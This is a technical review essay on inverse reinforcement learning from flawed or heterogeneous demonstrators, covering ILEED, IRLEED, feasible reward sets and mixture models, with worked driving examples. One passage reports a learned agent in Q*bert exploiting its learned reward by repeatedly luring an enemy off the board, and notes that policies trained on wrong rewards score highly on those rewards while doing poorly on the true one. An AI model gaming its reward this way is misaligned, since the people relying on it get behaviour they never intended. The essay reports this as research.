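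*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) identifies two weaknesses in using random noise to make a policy worse. The effect of the noise depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and noise does not produce every kind of bad performance. More systematic ways of making the policy worse gave rewards that matched the true reward at least as well as those learned with random noise.

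Random noise also makes a demonstrator's habits look like goals. For example, the driver who wrongly thinks the left lane is faster always uses it. A copy of this driver uses the left lane every time without noise, 75% of the time when half its choices are random, and 50% when all of them are. The best-ranked drives therefore contain the most left-lane driving, so the reward D-REX learns favors the left lane. SSRR is likely to make the same mistake, because its provisional reward comes from the same demonstrations. A person could correct the mistake by ranking real drives by arrival time, if some of those drives used the right lane.

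### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

A learner can do without rankings if it knows who gave which demonstration. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone is a more or less noisy version of the same expert. In their model, ILEED, demonstrator i chooses action a with probability

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s)·π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

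where π\* is the expert's policy, |A| is the number of actions, and ρᵢ(s) is the demonstrator's skill in state s. With a skill of 1 they act like the expert, and with a skill of 0 they choose at random. Skill depends on two lists of numbers, one for the abilities that the state requires and one for how much of each ability the demonstrator has. The learner multiplies matching entries, adds up the products, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. It then searches for the policy and the two kinds of list that maximise

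Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

over all recorded actions.

The two drivers who both like speed go fast 98.2% and 73.1% of the time, so a learner that copies their combined data goes fast 85.7% of the time. ILEED can explain both drivers with an expert who always goes fast and skills of 0.96 and 0.46, and its policy would then be better than either driver's. But an expert who goes fast 98.2% of the time, with skills of 1 and 0.48, fits the data equally well, so the likelihood cannot determine whether the first driver ever makes a mistake. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can resolve this ambiguity if it already knows which abilities each state requires and the states' requirements overlap in the right way. A change in the estimate of someone's skill in one state then affects the predictions for other states.

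In a small grid with moving obstacles, where only one of ten simulated demonstrators was competent, ILEED earned 0.91 out of a maximum of 1 and cloning earned 0.18. Beliaev and colleagues also used 300 demonstrations from six people in a task where a robot arm puts a nut on a rod. Averaged over seven selections from these demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time and the best cloning method 61.6%. With all 300, both succeeded 78% of the time. ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by skill from their endgame moves.

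A learner can outperform every demonstrator by combining their strengths. In simulation, three specialists each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the others. A learner trained on their demonstrations with ILEED averaged 0.70 over the tasks, compared with 0.44 for the best specialist. But when the specialists acted correctly half the time outside their speciality, the best specialist averaged 0.90 and ILEED 0.86.

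ILEED learns a policy but not a reward function, so it doesn't recover the demonstrators' intentions. It also assumes that mistakes are random, so a driver who makes the same mistake every day can look like an expert.

### Giving each demonstrator a bias

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, address both limitations with a method called IRLEED. They assume that all demonstrators share a true reward r, but that demonstrator i acts on a distorted version of it, r + εᵢ, with precision βᵢ:

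πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp( βᵢ·Qsoft(s, a) )

where Qsoft is the soft value under r + εᵢ, and βᵢ plays the role of the noise parameter b. The learner chooses the shared reward, the biases and the precisions that make the recorded behaviour most probable. If the shared reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, each step changes θ in proportion to

Σᵢ βᵢ·(f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

where f̃ᵢ is the average feature total in demonstrator i's data and f̄ᵢ is the total the model predicts for them. Each bias changes in the same way, using only that demonstrator's term. More consistent demonstrators thus have more influence on the shared reward, even if what they do consistently is a mistake.

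The data do not determine how to divide the reward between the shared part and the biases. Suppose two equally precise drivers act as if w were 1.5 and 2.5. The shared value could be 2, with biases of −0.5 and 0.5, or 0, with biases of 1.5 and 2.5. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge this problem, and the neural-network version of IRLEED penalises large biases, which here favours a value of 2. That is reasonable if the drivers' biases cancel out. But if the true value is 1, both drivers overvalue speed, and the learner will too. The model also cannot distinguish a bias from a real difference in goals.

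In IRLEED's first experiment, five simulated demonstrators moved around a grid and gave 40 demonstrations each. Averaged over 121 combinations of bias and precision, IRLEED's policy performed 30.3% better than maximum entropy IRL's. In one example, biased demonstrators visited one corner too often, so maximum entropy IRL overvalued it, and IRLEED removed the error. But the biases came from a distribution centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out.

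The second experiment used two simple control tasks, each with three simulated demonstrators. The table shows how well each method did in Lunar Lander when it learned only from recorded data. A score of 1 matches the best demonstrator, and IQ-Learn is the standard IRL method on which Beliaev and Pedarsani built IRLEED:

| Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
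| Noisy | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

ILEED did worst relative to IRLEED when the demonstrators were biased, as its assumption of random mistakes would suggest.

The Atari experiments combined games played by a trained agent with recordings of skilled people. IRLEED beat the other methods but scored well below its demonstrators. It scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Q*bert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ-Learn. The trained agent's demonstrations averaged 1,285 and 14,760, and the human ones were better still. On Hopper, with one good, one mediocre and one very poor demonstrator, IRLEED again beat IQ-Learn but did worse than either method did with the good demonstration alone.

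Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred reward only in the grid, because rewards in the other tasks are hard to interpret. They do not guarantee that IRLEED finds a better reward than standard IRL.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEOS-IL, which appears to improve substantially on ILEED. It trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator produced each action. If demonstrators differ in how often they act well, these guesses carry information about which actions are good. The learner turns this information into a score for each action, uses the score as a reward, and keeps refining it as it practises. In one test on Ant, only 5% to 15% of the demonstrators' actions came from a well-trained policy. LEOS-IL earned a reward of 5,932, compared with 1,377 for ILEED and 6,766 for the well-trained policy itself. Pan and colleagues did not compare LEOS-IL with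 IRLEED, T-REX or D-REX. All their demonstrators were mixtures of the same good policy and the same bad one, which is what the method assumes.

LEOS-IL can separate the two kinds of action but can't reliably identify which kind is good. Its estimates are sometimes inverted, with the worst demonstrator rated the best, so an expert has to label at least one action. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing a reward from its opposite. One label is enough to solve it here only because the model has just two kinds of action.

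Some recent work in robotics does not try to infer a goal. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for example, describes a method that copies mixed-quality demonstrations but gives less weight to the parts that contain mistakes.

### Did the learner find the goal?

If a policy outscores its demonstrators, the learned reward was useful for that task but may still be wrong. In Q*bert, T-REX's reward function predicted the scores of new games poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It did so by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board for points, which no demonstrator had done.

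Comparing the learned reward with the true one, as Chen and colleagues did, is a better test. But a high correlation on one set of attempts may not hold once an agent optimises the reward and behaves in new ways. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that policies trained on wrong rewards tend to leave the range of the training data and then earn a high learned reward but a low true one. Irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the state all made the problem worse.

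Some features correlate with skill without being part of the goal. In Pong, T-REX learned to prefer long games, probably because the better of its losing demonstrators took longer to lose. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Ranked attempts would not correct this if the better players always got further to the right. The learner would need to see someone run right and miss the coin. Brown and colleagues removed one such feature by hiding the score and number of lives from T-REX, but designers can do this only for features they think of.

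T-REX can tolerate some wrong rankings if the errors are scattered. On Hopper, it coped with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the Atari games, and took the most common of six answers for each pair. The workers ranked between 59% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring better results, as T-REX did well in Beam Rider with 63% of pairs correct but scored almost nothing in Hero with 78%. More answers would not correct a bias that the workers shared. If they had all preferred a flashy style of play, asking more of them would only have made the learner more confident that style was the goal.

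Errors that all demonstrators share are harder to detect. If every driver brakes too late, but some later than others, a ranking by safety can still show that earlier braking is better, and T-REX may extrapolate beyond the best driver. If they all brake at the same point, the ranking contains no evidence about braking, and ILEED will treat that point as the expert's choice.

Sometimes the equipment limits every demonstrator. A person guiding a robot arm with a crude controller may take a detour because the controller cannot produce the direct movement. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out that T-REX, D-REX and SSRR assume that the demonstrator and the robot can take the same actions. A learner that makes this assumption may infer that the person wanted the detour.

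A learner could also assume an explicit limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this and studies which reward functions remain possible, whether or not a policy trained on them would beat the demonstrators.

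## Can several flawed demonstrators together reveal the right reward?

We can't learn how much worse the other options are by watching a driver who always takes the best one. A second driver who acts differently can help if we know roughly how much reward they lose by doing so. Suppose the rewards for going fast and going slow both lie between 0 and 1. The first driver is optimal and always goes fast, so fast must be worth at least as much as slow. The second always goes slow, and we know that they lose at most 0.2 per choice, so fast can be worth at most 0.2 more than slow. If we picture each possible pair of rewards as a point in a square, the first driver's choices rule out half the square, and adding the second driver's choices leaves 18% of it.

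Researchers call what remains the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function compatible with the behaviour and with the learner's assumptions about the demonstrators. Most IRL methods immediately pick one reward function from this set. The alternative is to keep the whole set, narrow it with each new demonstrator, and pick a reward function only when a decision requires one.

### Adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one

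Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, imagine a racing team with data from professionals, test drivers and young talents. They assume that one demonstrator is optimal, and that the learner knows a limit εᵢ on how much less any other demonstrator i earns, whatever state they start from. Let L(s, a) be how much less action a is worth than the optimal expert's choice in state s. Each extra demonstrator then adds the constraint

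Σ Nᵢ(s)·πᵢ(a | s)·L(s, a) ≤ εᵢ

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and Nᵢ(s) is the discounted number of times demonstrator i visits s. The left side is the total cost of everything the demonstrator does differently from the expert.

So a demonstrator who behaves exactly like the expert adds nothing, and neither does one whose limit is too loose. If the second driver went slow only one time in ten, a limit of 0.2 would mean that fast is worth at most 2 more than slow, which we already knew. The most useful extra demonstrators often act differently from the expert but lose little reward by doing so.

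These limits only cap how bad the alternatives can be. A reward function that makes the drivers indifferent between fast and slow satisfies both constraints in the example, and no further demonstrator of this kind can rule it out. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating the smaller set never takes less data than estimating the set for the optimal expert alone, and can take much more if the extra demonstrators act randomly.

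### The same goal in different surroundings

As Cao and colleagues showed, the set also shrinks when the learner watches people pursue the same goal under different conditions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every expert is optimal apart from an entropy bonus with weight α. If an expert's policy is π, the reward must have the form

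R(s, a) = α·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

but v can be any function of the state. This is potential shaping again, and it leaves one unknown number for each state.

A second expert, with a different discount factor or different transition probabilities, gives another expression for the same reward, with its own unknown function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, so there are |S||A| equations and 2|S| unknowns. The learner can recover the reward up to an added constant exactly when these equations have rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves only one unknown free. Cao and colleagues had found an equivalent condition, but this one is easier to check. It held in all 100 random environments that Rolland and colleagues tried. It also held on a grid of 100 squares for two pairs of experts. In one pair, one expert's moves went to a random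 neighbouring square 20% of the time and the other's 40%. The experts in the other pair differed only in their discount factors.

Some rewards can't be recovered from any number of experts. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes by itself whatever a driver does. A bonus for sunny days then adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it never affects a choice, and people's driving can't reveal how much they enjoy sunshine.

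For the same reason, the learner may not need to know about the bonus. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward compatible with the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a new environment whenever observing an expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. They tested this on a grid with wind that pushes the walker. Observing experts under four wind patterns wasn't enough to identify the reward, but it was enough to find an optimal policy for other wind patterns. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, with productivity shocks outside the firm's control, two experts left the reward undetermined until the learner was told that it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment. The learner could then recover the reward exactly.

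Two environments can pass the test and still be too similar to be useful. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference between two environments as an angle between the sets of rewards that each leaves undetermined. The larger this angle, the better the inferred reward transfers to a third environment.

A learner that can choose the environments needs fewer demonstrations. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then collects more wherever they would reveal most about the reward. In experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed. But it assumes, as Rolland and colleagues do, that the expert is optimal apart from noise of a known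 size. Varying the environment therefore helps when several rewards could explain the same good behaviour, but does little to correct for a demonstrator's flaws.

### When nobody is optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May 2026, keeps the limits and drops the optimal expert. It describes each demonstrator k by a list dₖ, which gives the share of time they spend on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Their average reward is then R·dₖ, the sum of each reward times its share. A reward function stays in the set if, for every demonstrator,

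SubOpt(R, dₖ) = max over d of R·d − R·dₖ ≤ εₖ

where the maximum is over all possible policies. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all states and actions, because otherwise a limit such as 0.1 would have no fixed meaning.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and shrinks it exactly when the demonstrator would exceed their limit under some reward function still in it. To measure how close the set is to the right answer, the paper takes the policy d\* that is best under the true reward and computes the most it could lose under any reward function in the set. I call this the worst-case error.

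The first recovery theorem applies when some demonstrator, or some weighted average of demonstrators, is close to the best policy:

worst-case error ≤ min over averages (d, ε) of ( ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε )

‖d − d\*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, and ε is the limits averaged in the same way. If always going fast is best, a driver who goes fast 95% of the time with a limit of 0.05 differs from d\* by 0.05 for each of the two actions, so the error is at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

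The second theorem doesn't ask for a demonstrator close to the best policy. Take any wrong reward R̃ under which d\* loses more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reference reward R′, under which d\* is optimal, that meet two conditions. Under R′, the demonstrator must nearly use up their limit, losing between εₖ − δ and εₖ. And d\* must lead the demonstrator by more under R̃ than under R′, so that

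(R̃ − R′)·(d\* − dₖ) > 0

The demonstrator's loss under R̃ is then

SubOpt(R̃, d\*) + (R̃ − R′)·(d\* − dₖ) + SubOpt(R′, dₖ) > δ + 0 + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ

which breaks the limit and removes R̃. If the learner can remove every such reward in this way, the worst-case error is at most δ.

This condition is very demanding. Suppose fast is worth 0.4 and slow 0.6, although going fast is really best. No driver can lose more than 0.2 under this reward, however they drive, so limits of 0.2 or more will never remove it. The second theorem cannot help, because it needs a demonstrator who does worse than d\* under the wrong reward, and nobody goes slow less often than someone who always goes fast. The same problem arises in larger environments, where a reward that is almost equal everywhere makes everyone almost optimal. The worst-case error can therefore become small only if at least one limit is small. (A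 small limit need not mean a skilled demonstrator. If the true reward is spread thinly over many states, even bad mistakes cost little on this scale.)

### Where likelihood and rankings go wrong

The paper also constructs cases in which the first theorem guarantees a small error but older methods make a large one. Suppose one driver goes fast 95% of the time with a limit of 0.05, and three others always go slow with a limit of 1, which gives no information about the reward. The first driver's limit ensures that slow is worth at most 0.053 more than fast, whatever the others do. But because most of the driving is slow, a maximum entropy learner that assumes b = 1 for all four drivers infers a reward of 0 for fast and 1 for slow. If the slow drivers have a lower b, the same mistake still occurs with more of them. The proof fixes each b in advance, so it does not cover IRLEED, which estimates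 the demonstrators' precision from the data.

The case against ranking methods such as T-REX is weaker. It uses an example with three routes, A, B and C, of which A is the best. One driver always takes A, two take B 99% of the time and A otherwise, and one always takes C. The learner is given comparisons that rank each of the first three drivers above the last, but none that rank the first above the two who prefer B. Since the rewards must add up to 1 and two of the three comparisons mainly favour B, the ranking method gives B the whole reward. Adding the two missing comparisons would correct this completely, and a full ranking would normally provide them to T-REX. The feasible set also has an advantage here, because it uses the information that the first driver's limit is 0.

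### Portals and arithmetic tools

Even a small feasible set contains reward functions that are useless for choosing actions, such as a constant one. The paper therefore selects the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. It tests this rule on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry a walker from one square to another. Demonstrators who don't know about a portal take the route that would be best without it. The learner received 100 walks from each demonstrator and used a limit of 0.1 for all of them.

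The table shows how much the truly best policy would lose under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
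| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more interesting because no demonstrator in that group is close to optimal. At any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators act as if it weren't there, and a method that fits their combined behaviour learns to do the same. The feasible-set method appears to combine what the specialists know.

However, a reward that is equal everywhere would get a perfect error score of 0, because all policies perform equally well under it. The selection rule avoids that reward, but a low score still shows only that the inferred reward is compatible with the best policy. Training a policy on the inferred reward and measuring its performance under the true one would be a more convincing test.

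The second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method succeeded 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. It averaged 70.2%, while maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

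This comparison favours the new method. The method's baseline solution had "unknown" in place of every tool, the same word the demonstrators wrote when they made a mistake. A rule that rewards whatever the demonstrators do and the baseline doesn't will therefore favour the correct calls almost automatically. The maximum entropy learner had no such example of failure, so the test doesn't show how much the limits contributed.

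### What the learner has to know

The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because behaviour alone can't establish how much someone is losing. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward. Suppose one driver always goes fast, another always goes slow, and the limit on each driver's loss is set at 0.1. Only rewards for fast between 0.45 and 0.55 remain. If the true reward is 0.9 for fast and 0.1 for slow, the learner has excluded it. The learner gets no warning, because an equal reward for everything satisfies any limits and so the set of remaining rewards is never empty.

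When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. This requires separate evidence of what good performance is. The limits also apply to rewards scaled to add up to 1 over all states and actions, and few people could say how much a colleague loses on that scale.

All the demonstrators must also share one true reward. The same two drivers might both be excellent at getting what they want, but one might love speed and the other hate it. A limit of 0.1 would be correct for each driver's own goal, but the learner would still conclude that both are nearly indifferent to speed, which is the same mistake that results from fitting a pooled reward.

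### Choosing from what remains

Suppose the limits are right and the drivers share a goal. In the first example, fast is worth between 0 and 0.2 more than slow. A car has to decide whether to pay a toll, worth 0.12, to use a road where it can go fast. If it picks one of the remaining pairs of rewards arbitrarily, it may decide either way. If it weights them all equally, the average difference is about 0.1, which is less than the toll, so it shouldn't pay. It also shouldn't pay if it compares the worst cases, because paying could lose up to 0.12 and not paying at most 0.08.

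Equal weights look neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that they can make some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. They propose weights that make every policy equally likely in advance. The policy with the lowest average loss is then the best policy for the average reward, or centroid, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. Up to scale and an added constant, the centroids turn out to be very simple:

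| Behavioural model | Centroid reward for action a in a state the expert visits |
|---|---|
| Optimality | 1 if the expert takes a, 0 otherwise |
| Boltzmann rationality | log of π(a \| s) divided by the probability of the expert's most likely action |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a \| s) |

The first of these is the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, and the last is the one built only from observed frequencies. So a learner that averages evenly over all the unknowns ends up copying the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in simulations on a grid where the new environment reversed the effect of every arrow. The centroid policy mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the same squares. This is reasonable when nothing else is known, but the centroid is a poor guess at the expert's goal.

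An advantage of the worst-case approach is that it measures how much the learner doesn't know. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli first specify what the learner will use the reward for and how to measure the loss from a wrong answer. The learner then chooses the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards consistent with the feedback. That worst-case loss also shows whether the feedback is good enough for the purpose.

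In their example, a person values three kinds of object along a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner has to estimate how strongly this person prefers always steering right to always steering left, for which the true value is 0.39. After six demonstrations and comparisons, the set of rewards consistent with the feedback still allows any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

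An answer of 0.2 give or take 0.82 doesn't show which direction the person prefers, but the learner can recognise this and ask for more feedback. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles only this kind of comparison between two policies. The safest policy is generally much harder to compute and can be overcautious. The guarantee also covers only rewards still in the set, so it fails if an incorrect limit has already removed the true reward.

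## What happens when demonstrators want different things?

Combining demonstrations from several flawed demonstrators works only if they all share a goal, and often they don't. Two taxi drivers with the same pick-up point and destination may take different routes because one passenger wants a cheap ride and the other a quick one, as Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) point out in *LiMIIRL*. A single reward function fitted to both rides may not describe either one accurately.

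### A preference that nobody holds

Suppose 60% of drivers like speed (w = 2) and 40% dislike it just as strongly (w = −2). All of them have b = 1 and supply the same number of choices. The first group goes fast 98.2% of the time and the second 1.8%, so the share of fast choices in the pooled data is

0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.596

A learner that assumes one Boltzmann-rational driver with b = 1 will infer w = ½·log(0.596/0.404), or about 0.2. No driver in the data has a preference that weak. The learner's model can explain different choices in the same situation only as noise, so it treats disagreement between drivers as noise. More data of the same kind will only narrow the estimate around 0.2.

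A car that maximises this pooled reward always goes fast. That suits the first group, but everyone in the second group gets −2 per choice when they could have had 2.

If the car had to treat everyone alike, going fast would still be the better policy on average. But pooling hides the fact that there are two groups the car could treat differently. The learner could detect them if the data showed which choices came from the same driver, because the pooled model predicts that 21% of drivers will go fast three times in a row, but 57% do.

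### Sorting drivers by their goals

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, use these patterns to sort demonstrations by goal. They assume that there are K goals, each with its own reward parameters θₖ, and that a share ρₖ of the demonstrations comes from goal k. The probability of a demonstration ξ is then

P(ξ) = Σ ρₖ·P(ξ | θₖ)

where the sum runs over the goals, and P(ξ | θₖ) multiplies together the Boltzmann probabilities of all the actions in ξ. Statisticians call this a mixture model.

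When neither the demonstrators' groups nor the groups' rewards are known, expectation-maximisation (EM) can estimate both. It starts with a guess, then alternates between using the current rewards to estimate which group each demonstrator belongs to and running ordinary IRL on each group to update its reward.

The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that demonstration i came from goal k:

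zᵢₖ = ρₖ·P(ξᵢ | θₖ) / Σ ρⱼ·P(ξᵢ | θⱼ)

Suppose for now that the two groups are equally common and a driver chooses fast, fast, slow. These choices have probability 0.982² × 0.018 if the driver likes speed and 0.018² × 0.982 if not. The first number is 54.6 times the second, so the driver belongs to the speed-loving group with probability 54.6/55.6 = 0.982.

The maximisation step then looks for the shares and rewards that make the following sum as large as possible:

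Σ zᵢₖ·log ρₖ + Σ zᵢₖ·log P(ξᵢ | θₖ)

Both sums run over all demonstrations and goals. The first contains only the shares and the second only the rewards, so the learner can maximise them separately. The best value of ρₖ is the average of zᵢₖ over all demonstrations. Finding the best θₖ is an ordinary IRL problem in which demonstration i has weight zᵢₖ. The learner then repeats the expectation step with the new values.

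This works quickly for our drivers. Suppose the learner sees three choices from each of a very large number of drivers, and starts by assuming that the two groups are equally common, with weights w = 0.5 and w = −0.5. After one round, it estimates that 58.8% of drivers are in the first group and that the weights are 1.47 and −1.15. After the second round, the estimates are 59.7%, 2.03 and −1.87.

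EM can also get stuck. If the learner starts with the same weight for both groups, it can't use a driver's behavior to tell which group the driver belongs to. It then infers w = 0.2 for both groups, which is the pooled reward, and stays there.

No starting point helps when demonstrations are very short. If each driver makes only one choice, two opposed groups produce exactly the same data as a single group with w = 0.2. Two groups have three unknowns, which are the weight for each group and the share of drivers in one of them. When every driver makes n choices in the same situation, the data provide n independent numbers, which are the counts of drivers who went fast once, twice and so on up to n times. So the learner needs at least three choices per driver for two groups, and 2K − 1 for K groups. Demonstrations that cover many different situations contain more information per person.

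Once the learner has found the groups, it can use them to serve a new driver. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues merge the groups' rewards into an average, weighting each by the probability that the driver belongs to that group, and choose the best policy for the merged reward. For the driver who chose fast, fast, slow, the merged weight is 0.982 × 2 − 0.018 × 2 = 1.93. Before a new driver has done anything, the merged weight is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so the car goes fast, just as it would with the pooled reward. The mixture improves on pooling only when there is some evidence about which group the driver belongs to. Without that evidence, the group probabilities still show that the driver's preference is uncertain, so the car could ask.

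Merging demonstrators also adds their rewards together, so the relative sizes of those rewards matter. But behaviour determines only the product bw, where b is how consistently people choose and w is how much they care, so a group that seems to care less may just be less consistent.

### When the number of goals is unknown

EM needs to be told how many goals there are. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, remove this requirement with a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. The learner repeatedly takes one demonstration out and reassigns it. Before looking at the behaviour, it gives the demonstration these probabilities:

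P(join a group of n) = n / (M − 1 + α)

P(start a new group) = α / (M − 1 + α)

M is the total number of demonstrations, and α controls how readily new groups form. For example, if α = 1 and the learner has sorted nine drivers into groups of six and three, a tenth driver has a prior probability of 0.6 of joining the first group, 0.3 of joining the second, and 0.1 of starting a third. The prior therefore favors larger groups, but the learner also considers how well each group's reward explains what the driver did. Groups that lose all their members disappear.

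Choi and Kim's rewards are weighted sums of features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks instead. All goals share one network that turns the raw features into more useful ones, and each goal has its own small function that computes a reward from them.

The researcher no longer has to choose K but must choose α. In Bighashdel and colleagues' tests with three true goals, a higher α produced more groups. Performance was best when α was between 0.5 and 1, but checking this required knowing the true rewards.

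### Goals that change along the way

So far, each demonstration has had one goal from start to finish. But a driver might go fast three times and then slow three times. Under a mixture of fixed goals, half of these choices are mistakes whichever group the driver is in, and the sequence has a probability of about 1 in 180,000. If the model allows a 10% chance of changing goals before each new choice, the same sequence is more than 5,000 times as probable.

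*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) introduces hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which allows for such changes. The method assumes that the demonstrator always has one of K goals and that the probability of switching to another depends only on the current one. The learner again uses EM, but estimates the probability that each goal was active at each step, using the steps before and after it as well. It then fits each reward function to all the steps, weighting each step by the probability that the function's goal was active.

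An animal that gradually gets tired or full does not fit this model well, because its probability of switching depends on everything it has done so far. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) therefore replaces the fixed switching probabilities with a small recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of the demonstration.

### One task, several styles

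Two tennis players may both want to win but prefer different styles of play. A mixture model would learn two unrelated reward functions for them, each from only part of the data. Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), by Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, splits each reward in two:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

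MSRD combines a task reward R₀, which all demonstrators share, with a reward Sᵢ for each style i, weighted by αᵢ. It trains the combined rewards with adversarial IRL and penalises large style rewards, so anything the styles have in common tends to end up in R₀, where the learner has to represent it only once.

MSRD needs to be told which style each demonstration used, and it assumes that everyone performs the task nearly as well as possible. It would not help with drivers who want opposite things, because both groups do well only under a shared reward that gives speed almost no weight.

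### Tests where the goals were known

Mixture models can sort demonstrations well in simple environments. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used a small grid with puddles and 12 demonstrations from two imaginary experts, one who avoided the puddles and one who ignored them. EM sorted the unambiguous routes correctly. One route was compatible with either goal, and after the first round EM gave a probability of 0.3 that it came from the expert who avoided puddles. EM was allowed five groups but found only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies.

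One person then drove in a simulator in four styles, such as avoiding both collisions and the roadside, or hitting every car. Given a new drive in one of these styles, the mixture scored higher on that style's reward than either a learner that pooled all the data or one that used only the new drive.

Starting points matter more in harder environments. Choi and Kim simulated three highway drivers with different goals and gave the learner three demonstrations of each. EM with the correct number of groups lost an average of 4.53 in reward, compared with 0.52 for a learner that treated every demonstration separately. Choi and Kim attribute this loss to local optima, solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist. Allowing EM six groups reduced the loss to 0.89, and the Dirichlet-process method lost about 0.35.

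Another experiment used 12 demonstrations from four players of Mario Bros. EM failed to match the demonstrations to the players even after 100 restarts. The Dirichlet-process method put only one demonstration in the wrong player's group, though it split another player's games between two groups.

Snoswell and colleagues show that the likelihood may give little warning of a bad solution. In their simulated grids, each walker preferred one of three kinds of terrain. They compared EM from a random start with EM that started from groups of demonstrations with similar features. A third learner knew the true groups. The table gives averages over 100 grids, and lower numbers are better in every column:

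| Starting point | Error in predicting new demonstrations | Error in sorting them | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Groups with similar features | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True groups known | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The first column is the average of −log P(ξ). By this measure, a random start was only 2% worse than the alternatives, but the rewards it produced lost nearly twice as much. With real people, a researcher could calculate only the first column.

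Snoswell and colleagues prove that their starting point is close to a local optimum if each group's typical demonstrations are close to each other and far from those of other groups. This is often reasonable, but it assumes that people who behave alike want the same thing.

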